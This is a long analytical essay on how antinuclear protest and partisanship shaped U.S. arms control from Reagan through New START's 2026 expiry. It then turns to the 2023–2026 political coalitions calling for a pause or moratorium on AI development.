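Protest may have mattered because Reagan already held antinuclear views. Knopf mentions some evidence that the freeze "helped tease out a latent streak of anti-nuclear sentiment" in him. The historian Stephanie Freeman, author of *Dreams for a Decade*, goes further in *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman* (Johnson 2024). She says that Reagan met the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott at the White House in December 1982. His daughter Patti Davis had arranged the meeting, and he later mentioned Caldicott in National Security Council discussions of arms control.

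Freeman takes Reagan's mentions of activists as proof that they influenced policy. But by her account, he thought the movement's strategy would endanger the country, and he mentioned activists because he felt he had to show that his own strategy was better. He might have paid as much attention to critics he only wanted to defeat. Thangam, who reviewed Freeman's book for Air University Press, admired it but judged that its evidence ranges from solid to circumstantial.

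### The fall of 1983

Other historians think Reagan changed course because several events frightened him within a few weeks. On October 10, 1983, he watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed", and concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". The need for a deterrent would also have justified more missiles, so the entry is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

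At about the same time, according to The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, Reagan learned in a briefing on the nuclear war plans that even a winnable nuclear war would kill at least 60 million people. In November, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which commanders practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer in London who was secretly working for the British, reported that Moscow had urgently ordered its stations in Western Europe to look for signs of a real attack.

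McFarlane recalled that Gordievsky's report bothered Reagan, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). On November 18, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that it had no intention of attacking. The same day, he and Shultz discussed a private channel to Moscow.

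Beth Fischer's book *The Reagan Reversal* focuses on these weeks. *Reagan's Plan*, a critical review from the Hoover Institution, sets out her argument. On October 31, 1983, the deputy secretary of state called the Soviet Union the greatest threat to American and global security. On January 16, 1984, Reagan said that the main threat to both countries was nuclear war and that they had a common interest in avoiding it. Fischer concludes that Reagan himself changed course, shaken by the film, the briefing, the exercise and the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in September. She rejects two other explanations, that he was positioning himself for the election and that Shultz and McFarlane had taken control of policy.

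The reviewer replies that the January speech, which opened by claiming that American strength had been restored, was a change of tactics within a long-held strategy. Reagan had been promising peace through strength since the 1970s.

Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that Able Archer never brought the world close to nuclear war. The Soviet system for detecting a surprise attack, which supposedly raised the alarm, was still little more than a research project. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union during Able Archer, had told East Germany's security chief in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

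If Miles is right, the danger was much smaller than many accounts suggest. That wouldn't refute Fischer, because Reagan acted on what he believed, and Miles accepts that some people in the West may have come to believe in a near miss. The timing is a bigger problem for Fischer's argument. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, suspects that Gordievsky's warning was decisive, but in Arms Control Wonk's *The Turn* (2009) he calls the evidence indirect and asks when the warning reached Reagan. By one account the CIA received it within weeks after the exercise, so Reagan may not have seen it when he wrote his November 18 diary entry.

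### Missiles as bargaining chips

Bush argued that the Soviets came to terms because the United States built more weapons. The historian Luke Griffith makes a more specific version of this case in his 2025 review of Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, which he says exaggerates what activists achieved. He argues that Reagan ignored the freeze movement's call to stop deploying new weapons, put hundreds of missiles in Western Europe and then traded them for the Soviet ones. Griffith also notes that Reagan had been calling since March 1978 for the kind of on-site inspections that the INF Treaty required.

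The strongest argument against the claim that the freeze campaign produced the 1987 INF Treaty is that a freeze in 1982 would have left Reagan with no intermediate-range missiles to trade.

Lettow thinks the pressure was also economic. Secret directives from 1982 and early 1983 aimed to make Moscow bear the full burden of its economic failings, and a race to build missile defenses threatened to add to that burden. At Geneva in 1985, Gorbachev would not agree to any arms reductions unless Reagan gave up SDI.

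The buildup explanation fits the sequence of events poorly, though. When the American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks, and four more years passed before a treaty. The missiles may have given Reagan leverage, but Andropov did not give in to it. The explanation fits SDI even less well. If fear of SDI brought Gorbachev to the table, he should have held out for limits on it, but in February 1987 he dropped that condition and got nothing in return.

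Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders reject Bush's explanation, but they would probably have done so whether or not it was true, just as Reagan's officials had an interest in crediting their own policy. Shultz's testimony is stronger evidence because it goes against his own side's interest. In Wittner's account, Shultz says that the United States basically couldn't deploy new land-based missiles, and that this weakness "argued very strongly" for pushing ahead with START. Washington therefore negotiated on long-range weapons partly because its buildup had stalled.

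### Gorbachev and the Western scientists

Gorbachev had help working out his ideas about security. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which Knopf calls the definitive account, is a history of the ties that Western scientists and activists formed with influential people in Moscow. These Westerners could offer Soviet reformers arguments and technical proposals, which reached the Soviet government without depending on American elections or Congress.

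In one of these proposals, Randall Forsberg and European colleagues argued that armies should be able to defend their own territory but not invade anyone else's. Evangelista writes that such ideas caught on in the Soviet Union after Gorbachev took power and did much to demilitarize Europe. A Soviet army unable to attack would also have weakened NATO's case for keeping nuclear weapons in Europe.

The clearest sign that activists influenced Gorbachev comes from February 1987, when he attended a three-day forum in Moscow with activists, socialists and left-leaning politicians from abroad. Freeman told Johnson that Gorbachev later said these conversations had shaped his decision that month to seek a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Wittner quotes notes from a Politburo meeting in which Gorbachev told his colleagues that the offer would be "our response to the state of public opinion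 around the world".

The Politburo notes are better evidence than Gorbachev's public tributes to the peace movement, such as the one he gave The Washington Post just before Reagan's 1988 visit to Moscow, when he had good reason to flatter Western readers. But even in private, a leader who says he is responding to public opinion may mean only that he wants to look good. Gorbachev also had world opinion in mind rather than American opinion specifically, and the American freeze campaign had by then lost most of its momentum.

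In Evangelista's account, Gorbachev himself was also indispensable. Forsberg had been developing her ideas about defense since the 1970s, but they caught on in Moscow only after 1985. Freeman similarly argues that activists in both countries gained influence because they had allies in government.

### What the dates show

The order of events rules out some claims about the freeze movement's influence, though it cannot settle the whole argument. In May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, Reagan promised to pursue talks on intermediate-range missiles as seriously as their deployment. He announced the zero option that November. The American freeze campaign was then little known outside a few states, so it can hardly have caused either decision.

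European protesters probably prompted Reagan to offer Moscow the zero option. He recalled that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands of people were demonstrating. On the night he announced it, Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20", according to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. But the administration did not yet want an agreement. Wittner also gives evidence that several officials wanted Moscow to refuse, and the directive that set out the offer gave American negotiators no fallback position.

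The American freeze fits the events of 1982 much better. Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution on March 10. On April 17 Reagan said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you". He proposed START on May 9. The administration had already announced plans for strategic talks in the fall of 1981, so the movement did not create them. It most likely hastened the talks and changed how Reagan spoke about them, which is close to what Knopf found.

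By late 1983, there were too many possible causes of Reagan's policy to separate. That fall, he told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to see Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark fits both Wittner's explanation and Lettow's, since Reagan was responding to political pressure with an idea his own advisers disliked. The election was also approaching. Richard Wirthlin, who planned Reagan's campaign, remembered the fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability" and thought that in the summer of 1984 Walter Mondale was close enough to overtake Reagan.

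After 1985 the largest changes came from the Soviet side. Griffith writes that Reagan never wavered from the zero option, which is hard to reconcile with his equal-numbers offer of March 1983 unless that offer was a stopgap. The Soviets rejected both proposals at the time, but four years later, under Gorbachev, they accepted terms close to the zero option. Neither the protests nor the buildup had persuaded Gorbachev's predecessors to accept those terms.

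### Adopting the movement's language

The political scientist David Meyer has argued that the government absorbed the freeze movement by adopting its language. An administration that says it shares the protesters' fears and opens arms talks gives worried citizens a reason to stop protesting, even if it keeps building weapons.

White House memos show officials planning to co-opt the freeze movement. In 1982 James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, wrote that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". That April another aide, Red Cavaney, advised against deriding freeze supporters, since their beliefs might have strong moral roots. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes both memos and concludes that the campaign's success worked against it, as politicians used its popular slogan while diluting its proposal, and that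 SDI took away its momentum.

Some conservatives thought the freeze movement was influencing the administration. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative fundraising committee, complained to the White House in July 1982 that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration." He was exaggerating, since Reagan was fighting the freeze in Congress at the time, but his complaint came to look more reasonable over the next five years.

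Officials had borrowed the slogan "zero option" partly to calm protesters, and it later committed them to a treaty. Once Reagan had spent years promoting the zero option to Europeans, he could not easily refuse when Gorbachev agreed to it. Shultz said that reversing the position would have been "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted that she had gone along with the offer hoping the Soviets would never accept it.

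Cortright disputes the idea that the movement was finished after 1984. He notes that membership in some disarmament groups kept rising, and that activists began asking Congress to halt the arms race by cutting off its funding. In 1992 Congress ended funding for nuclear tests, which gave the campaign one part of Forsberg's original proposal, although by then the Soviet Union no longer existed.

### Putting a number on it

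One researcher has estimated the movement's influence as part of a comparison of past protests meant to inform AI activists. By this estimate, protest raised the chance of Reagan's shift toward arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15 points. If the shift had a 50 percent chance without protest, it would have had a 70 to 90 percent chance with it.

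These figures are one person's judgment after a few hours of reading about each movement. The researcher, who had taken part in AI protests, estimated how likely each outcome was with and without protest, then took the difference. An early version assumed that an outcome was certain given the protests because it had in fact happened. A reader objected that this exaggerated the effect of protest, and the researcher revised the work. The ranges don't come from a statistical model, and another careful reader of the same history could reach quite different ones.

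It makes sense to give protest more credit for the shift in Reagan's policy than for the treaties, since a treaty also needed a willing leader in Moscow. How much credit it deserves for the shift depends on which change is meant. Protest probably made a large difference to Reagan's opening strategic talks in 1982 instead of a year or two later, and to his sounding less casual about nuclear war. But he might well have sought deep cuts at some point in his eight years as president without it.

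## 1991 to 2026: how the parties treated later nuclear agreements

Heaney notes that the antinuclear movement has been mostly dormant since the end of the Cold War. Politicians therefore fought over later agreements without large protests. Republicans voted overwhelmingly for the three treaties that Republican presidents had signed and against the two that Democrats had signed. This suggests that arms control had not simply become a Democratic cause in the 1980s, since Republicans would then have opposed all five.

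| Treaty and year of vote | Signed by | President at the vote | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I, 1992 | George H. W. Bush (R) | George H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
| START II, 1996 | George H. W. Bush (R) | Bill Clinton (D) | 87–4 | 100% | 91% |
| Test ban, 1999 | Bill Clinton (D) | Bill Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | George W. Bush (R) | George W. Bush (R) | 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
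| New START, 2010 | Barack Obama (D) | Barack Obama (D) | 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

The percentages are based only on senators who voted yes or no. The gap between the parties was 10 points or less on each nuclear treaty signed by a Republican president, 93 points on the test ban and 67 points on New START.

### Cuts under George H. W. Bush

Some of the largest nuclear cuts by Republican presidents never went to the Senate. On September 27, 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviets to respond in kind but did not wait for an agreement or arrange inspections. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

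Republicans had attacked the freeze as unverifiable, and their 1980 platform had rejected "unilateral moratoria". Bush's cuts were unilateral and unverified, yet few in his party objected. The Soviet Union was collapsing by then, so the risk was much smaller than in 1982. A Democrat who made the same announcement might also have met little opposition.

START I, the strategic arms treaty that Reagan had proposed in 1982, reached the Senate ten years later. In *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Bush (1992) said the treaty would cut the two sides' strategic weapons by about 40 percent and stressed that these were true reductions, "not just limitations or controls". The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) lists five Republicans and one Democrat voting against it. Four of the six (Jesse Helms, Steve Symms, Malcolm Wallop and Ernest Hollings)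 had also voted against the INF Treaty.

Bush signed START II in January 1993, less than three weeks before he left office, and the Senate approved it three years later (Voteview, *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 619*, 1996). By then Bill Clinton was president, and Republicans controlled the Senate. In *Statement on Senate Ratification of the START II Nuclear Arms Reduction Treaty*, Clinton (1996) said the two START treaties would together eliminate launchers that had carried more than 14,000 warheads. Republican senators helped a Democratic president complete the treaty, which suggests that they cared more about who had negotiated it than about who would get credit for completing it.

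They may not have been eager to advertise their support. According to the floor record published by GovInfo, Robert Dole, the majority leader, wanted to cancel the roll call, which would have let the treaty pass without a record of how each senator voted. Sam Nunn objected, and the vote went ahead. Dole gave no reason, but he was running for president against Clinton at the time.

### The test ban

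The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Clinton signed in 1996, would have banned all nuclear test explosions. A test ban was one part of Forsberg's freeze, and the United States had not tested a weapon since 1992. Leaders of both parties tried to put off the Senate vote, probably until 2001, but their talks failed on October 13, 1999, and the Senate rejected the treaty that evening. USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reported that only four Republicans voted for it. Forty-four Democrats also voted for it, and one, Robert Byrd, voted "present". According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the Senate had not defeated a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier.

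Republicans opposed the test ban treaty partly because of its terms, not only because Clinton had signed it. It would have stopped an activity permanently, as a freeze would, whereas the other four treaties limited or reduced the number of weapons. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests, or keep its own warheads reliable without testing them. Many Republicans would probably have raised the same objections if a Republican president had signed the treaty.

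### Two similar treaties, two different votes

The Moscow Treaty and New START allow a better comparison. George W. Bush signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002. It required the United States and Russia each to limit deployed strategic warheads to 1,700 to 2,200 within a decade. It had no inspections of its own and let both countries store warheads instead of destroying them. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". His attempt to strengthen verification failed 50 to 45. He and his party still supported the treaty, and the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) shows no votes against it.

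Barack Obama signed New START in April 2010. The treaty lowered the limit on deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 and created a new inspection system. It counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it could carry, so the limit makes the treaty look more ambitious than it was. According to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298*, 13 Republicans voted for New START and 26 voted against it. The treaty needed 65 votes, two-thirds of the senators voting, and passed with six to spare.

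### How a hawk's signature reassures people

The hawk's advantage is the idea that a leader known for toughness can make concessions to a rival with less political damage. People often put it as "only Nixon could go to China", after the 1972 visit by Richard Nixon, a lifelong anticommunist.

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) sets out the usual explanation. A president has intelligence reports and expert advisers, while most voters cannot tell whether a treaty is safe. They can, however, see who signed it. A dove, who generally favors cooperation, might sign a good treaty or a bad one, so voters learn little from his signature. A hawk dislikes making concessions, so if he signs, the treaty is probably safe.

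Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist at Stanford, has suggested a second reason. A leader from a hawkish party who negotiates moves toward the political center and may win over undecided voters. A dove who negotiates does not gain this way, and may instead have to act tough to avoid looking weak.

Several studies have found that the public supports cooperation with a rival more when a hawk pursues it, according to Goldfien. The evidence on how leaders actually behave is less clear. Some hawks make peace, but other studies find that leaders mostly act as their reputations suggest. If hawks regularly signed treaties and doves regularly refused to, the public would stop seeing them as hawks and doves, and hawks would lose their advantage.

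### The price of ratification

In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz tried to resolve this by asking what a dovish president would have to give up to get the same treaty approved. They built a mathematical model of a president, a senator whose vote decides the outcome, and a rival country that may not keep its word. The president knows whether the rival is trustworthy, but the senator does not.

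In the model, a country devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military, and its rival devotes a share *r*. A politician's satisfaction is (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*). The first term is the share of resources left for everything else. The second term is the country's share of what the two rivals are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician cares about it. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one.

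Suppose both countries devote 25 percent of their resources to the military. A president whose *g* is 1 does best to stay at 25 percent as long as the rival does. He would agree to a cut only if he expected the rival to make one too, so senators can infer from his signature that he expects the rival to cut. A president whose *g* is 0.64 would prefer to spend 15 percent even if the rival cut nothing. If he signs a treaty that cuts spending by ten percentage points, senators cannot tell whether he trusts the rival or wanted the cut anyway.

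The dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a senator who understands nuclear weapons and is more hawkish than most of his colleagues. The senator can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. His colleagues can still learn from his endorsement even though they know about the concessions, because a hawkish expert would demand much more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. The extra concessions a dove has to make are called the "ratification premium". The three researchers write that Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China, but he would have had to make larger concessions than Nixon.

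They compared two pairs of treaties, each with one from a Republican president and one from a Democrat. The first pair was SALT I and SALT II. Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff money for a new submarine and a new bomber, but Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway. Nixon expected trouble from the Republican right, but Alexander Haig, then Kissinger's deputy, pointed out that its members "have nowhere else to go".

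After Henry Jackson and the Republican leader, Howard Baker, came out against SALT II, Jimmy Carter sought an endorsement from Nunn, whom other senators trusted on military matters. In August 1979, Nunn and two colleagues asked for real increases in defense spending of at least 4 to 5 percent a year, rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, then on December 12 announced an increase of about 4 percent. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended the bargaining. Kreps and colleagues conclude that Carter came close to winning, though Nunn and 18 other senators were still writing to him on December 17 about America's slipping military position.

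The second pair was the Moscow Treaty and New START. Bush needed to offer senators hardly anything for the Moscow Treaty. Obama promised $80 billion for modernizing nuclear weapons when he sent New START to the Senate, and added about $4 billion after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterms, for a total of some $85 billion over ten years. His officials contacted Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican whom other senators in the party followed on the issue, at least 30 times. Kyl refused to support the treaty, but Bob Corker of Tennessee agreed to endorse it. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents also supported it in a newspaper article.

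Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, told researchers that Bush could have said "trust us", but that senators did not trust Obama to have made the best deal he could. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, said openly that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not negotiate hard enough.

These cases fit the model well, but four treaties are a small sample, and the treaties in each pair differed in more than the president's party. The Soviet Union looked more threatening in 1979 than in 1972, and Russia invaded Georgia between the two later votes. Only part of the $85 billion was a premium for the treaty, because Obama agreed that the arsenal needed modernizing and would have spent some of the money anyway.

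### Party loyalty as a simpler explanation

The votes could look similar even if nobody learned anything from a president's signature. Democrats generally like arms control, so most of them will vote for a treaty no matter who signs it. Republicans generally like it less, but they will support their own president. A Republican president therefore gets votes from both parties, while a Democratic president can count only on his own. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like one who thinks the treaty is unsafe.

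Party loyalty probably explains more of the New START vote than of the earlier votes. The parties had grown further apart by 2010, and Republicans had more to gain from defeating Obama. In the model, such polarization forces a Democratic president to concede more and accept smaller cuts to get approval.

The public played little part in this. Just before the New START vote, the Pew Research Center found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing. Voters who haven't heard of a treaty can't take a cue from who signed it, so if the hawk's advantage affected this vote, it did so mainly by influencing senators.

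Low public attention may also help explain why people still associate arms control with Democrats. A voter who follows the news loosely may hear that Obama signed a treaty with Russia but not that he promised billions for new weapons to get it approved. A Democratic president can therefore seem dovish to such voters even while increasing military spending.

Heaney finds some evidence that a party takes more antinuclear positions in its platform when it holds the White House, as one would expect if presidents want credit for keeping the peace.

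### When hawks refuse or withdraw

A reputation for toughness helps only a president who wants an agreement. In the model, there is no treaty if the largest cut a hawk would accept is smaller than the smallest cut the rival would accept. Hawks can also end treaties that earlier hawks made. In December 2001, George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty so that it could build a national missile defense. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, about three weeks after he signed the Moscow Treaty. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, which had never taken effect.

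In August 2019 Donald Trump took the United States out of the INF Treaty, saying Russia had deployed a cruise missile the treaty banned. Obama's administration had accused Russia of the same violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty.

The Senate approved Nixon's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Reagan's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with near-unanimous Republican support. Two later Republican presidents withdrew without asking the Senate, George W. Bush from the first and Donald Trump from the second.

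The rival also has to be willing to make a deal. Goldfien argues that Gorbachev's dovishness did at least as much to end the Cold War as Reagan's reputation did. Gorbachev did not have to win an election, so he could make concessions without first convincing Soviet voters that they were safe. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the late 1970s, when Israel's Menachem Begin, an elected hawk, made peace with Egypt's Anwar Sadat, an unelected dove. Because both of his cases ended in agreement, they show how such pairs can succeed but not how often hawks miss a chance for peace.

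### After New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years in 2021, the only extension it allowed, and it expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded the week the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a replacement.

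Six months later there was still no replacement. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had passed up Moscow's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that a Kremlin spokesman said at the end of September that talks should have begun "yesterday". Russia had an interest in blaming the United States for the delay. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote that month that the United States, Russia and China were all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons (Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026)).

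On November 19, Trump met Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, China. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words Reagan used in 1982, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump has wanted a three-way treaty since his first term. China has always refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries', and Trump's standing with Republican voters cannot remove that obstacle.

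A treaty signed by Trump would need many Democratic votes to pass the Senate, and he cannot assume that Democrats will support him as they supported Reagan and both Bushes. Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called Trump's summit with Putin "a historic embarrassment" and accused Trump of bowing down to America's adversaries for a photograph. Schumer was attacking a meeting held during the war in Ukraine, not an arms treaty, so his words are weak evidence of how Democrats would vote on one. In 2003 every Democrat who voted supported George W. Bush's arms treaty, though Kerry had called it flimsy.

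## 2023 to summer 2026: calls to pause AI from the left and the right

Scientists and technology executives, not politicians, made the first widely noticed call to pause AI. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for all AI labs to take a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The pause was to be verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

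The large companies kept building more powerful systems at full speed, as Morgan (2026) recounts. Besides asking for a delay, the signers had written that labs should develop powerful AI only when confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, though he wrote in TIME that six months was better than nothing. Later proposals mostly dropped the six-month figure and made the halt depend only on conditions.

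PauseAI (2024), an international protest group, wanted every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. A new agency, similar to the one that inspects civilian nuclear sites, would have to approve large training runs. Nobody could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 without guaranteeing its safety. A model would count as more powerful if, for example, its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Inspectors would look for secret training runs through methods such as tracking AI chips and monitoring electricity use. The ban might never end, since PauseAI accepted that controlling such systems may be impossible.

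PauseAI argued that no country or company would hold back for long while its rivals went ahead, so the pause had to be global. But it also wanted the United States to pause right away, which opponents could attack as unilateral restraint. The next version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2025) replaced the GPT-4 threshold with "the most powerful general AI systems", presumably because several companies had already passed GPT-4. A more radical group, Stop AI, seeks a permanent international ban. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, whereas PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

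### Bannon, Rice and the evangelicals

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement whose signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans.

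The signatories of the call for a superintelligence ban included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. More than 134,000 people have signed.

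The statement was easy to sign. No company had to stop selling an existing product, and the signers did not say who would enforce the ban or how anyone would measure public support. The Future of Life Institute advertised the signatures of seven former members of Congress from both parties, who no longer had to defend their positions in a primary.

A broader coalition formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. Hardin (2026) writes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the drafters worked on it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again. Walter Kim also signed; he is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the group to which Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech. Other religious conservatives who signed included Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Ryan Anderson of the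 Ethics and Public Policy Center. Signers from the left included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America and Ralph Nader. PauseAI signed too.

One of the 33 principles repeats the ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions. Most of the others concern more immediate problems, such as chatbots that encourage children to become attached to them, AI monopolies, and companies' legal liability for harm. A teachers' union and an evangelical leader could each find something they already wanted in the document. Their signatures show they were willing to appear together, but are weaker evidence that each would campaign for a halt. In a poll published with the declaration, 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Few people would say they want unsafe superintelligence,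 so the result doesn't show what respondents would give up to stop it.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a data-center moratorium. Their bill would temporarily ban building the facilities where companies train and run AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI".

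Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop data center construction and upgrades, including work already under way. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Companies could still train new models in existing data centers, so the moratorium would limit the growth of computing power without directly pausing frontier AI.

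The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before their release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and give them a share of the companies' wealth. They would also have to ensure that new data centers did not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and that the centers created union jobs and won local approval. A Republican who feared superintelligence could support the bill only by accepting this whole program, much as House Republicans in 1982 could vote for the freeze only by endorsing SALT II.

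The moratorium was also unilateral. The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said they would support a pause or a slowdown if other countries joined. Rather than wait for other countries, Sanders would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. This would pressure countries that depend on American chips, but it would not stop China from building data centers with its own chips.

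In *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, Daly judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, all nine cosponsors were Democrats, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March the sponsors said they wanted to protect "the future of humanity" from harmful AI products. The June summary replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", which is closer to what Democrats usually campaign on.

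In *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity*, the progressive journalists vanden Heuvel and Nichols (2026) endorsed the moratorium as a way to resist Trump and the technology billionaires. This partisan framing would encourage their readers but also give Trump's supporters a reason to stay away.

### Sanders's meeting with Chinese experts

A pause that left out China would be hard to defend in Washington, where both parties usually describe AI as a race with China. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that Sanders broke with this view in April. On April 29 he held a public discussion at the Capitol with American scientists, joined online by Chinese scientists, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The speakers included Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute,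 and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They warned that AI might threaten human existence and called for cooperation, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

Responsible Statecraft reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* stressed that two of the guests had links to China's science ministry. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American and Chinese scientists could sit down together.

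Sanders had a good answer, since nobody can arrange a mutual pause without talking to the other side. But the audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, so the meeting probably did little to persuade Republicans. In May, Sanders welcomed Trump's plan to discuss AI risks with Xi. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked the two leaders to let scientists from both countries work out "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior.

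### Humans First becomes a conservative group

Some activists tried to organize the left and the right together. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the group Humans First to 2025 talks between Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's *War Room* program, and leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Two people from the center incorporated the group in January 2026, and it launched publicly in March. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, led its left-wing coalition. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the rally before the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, led the right-wing one.

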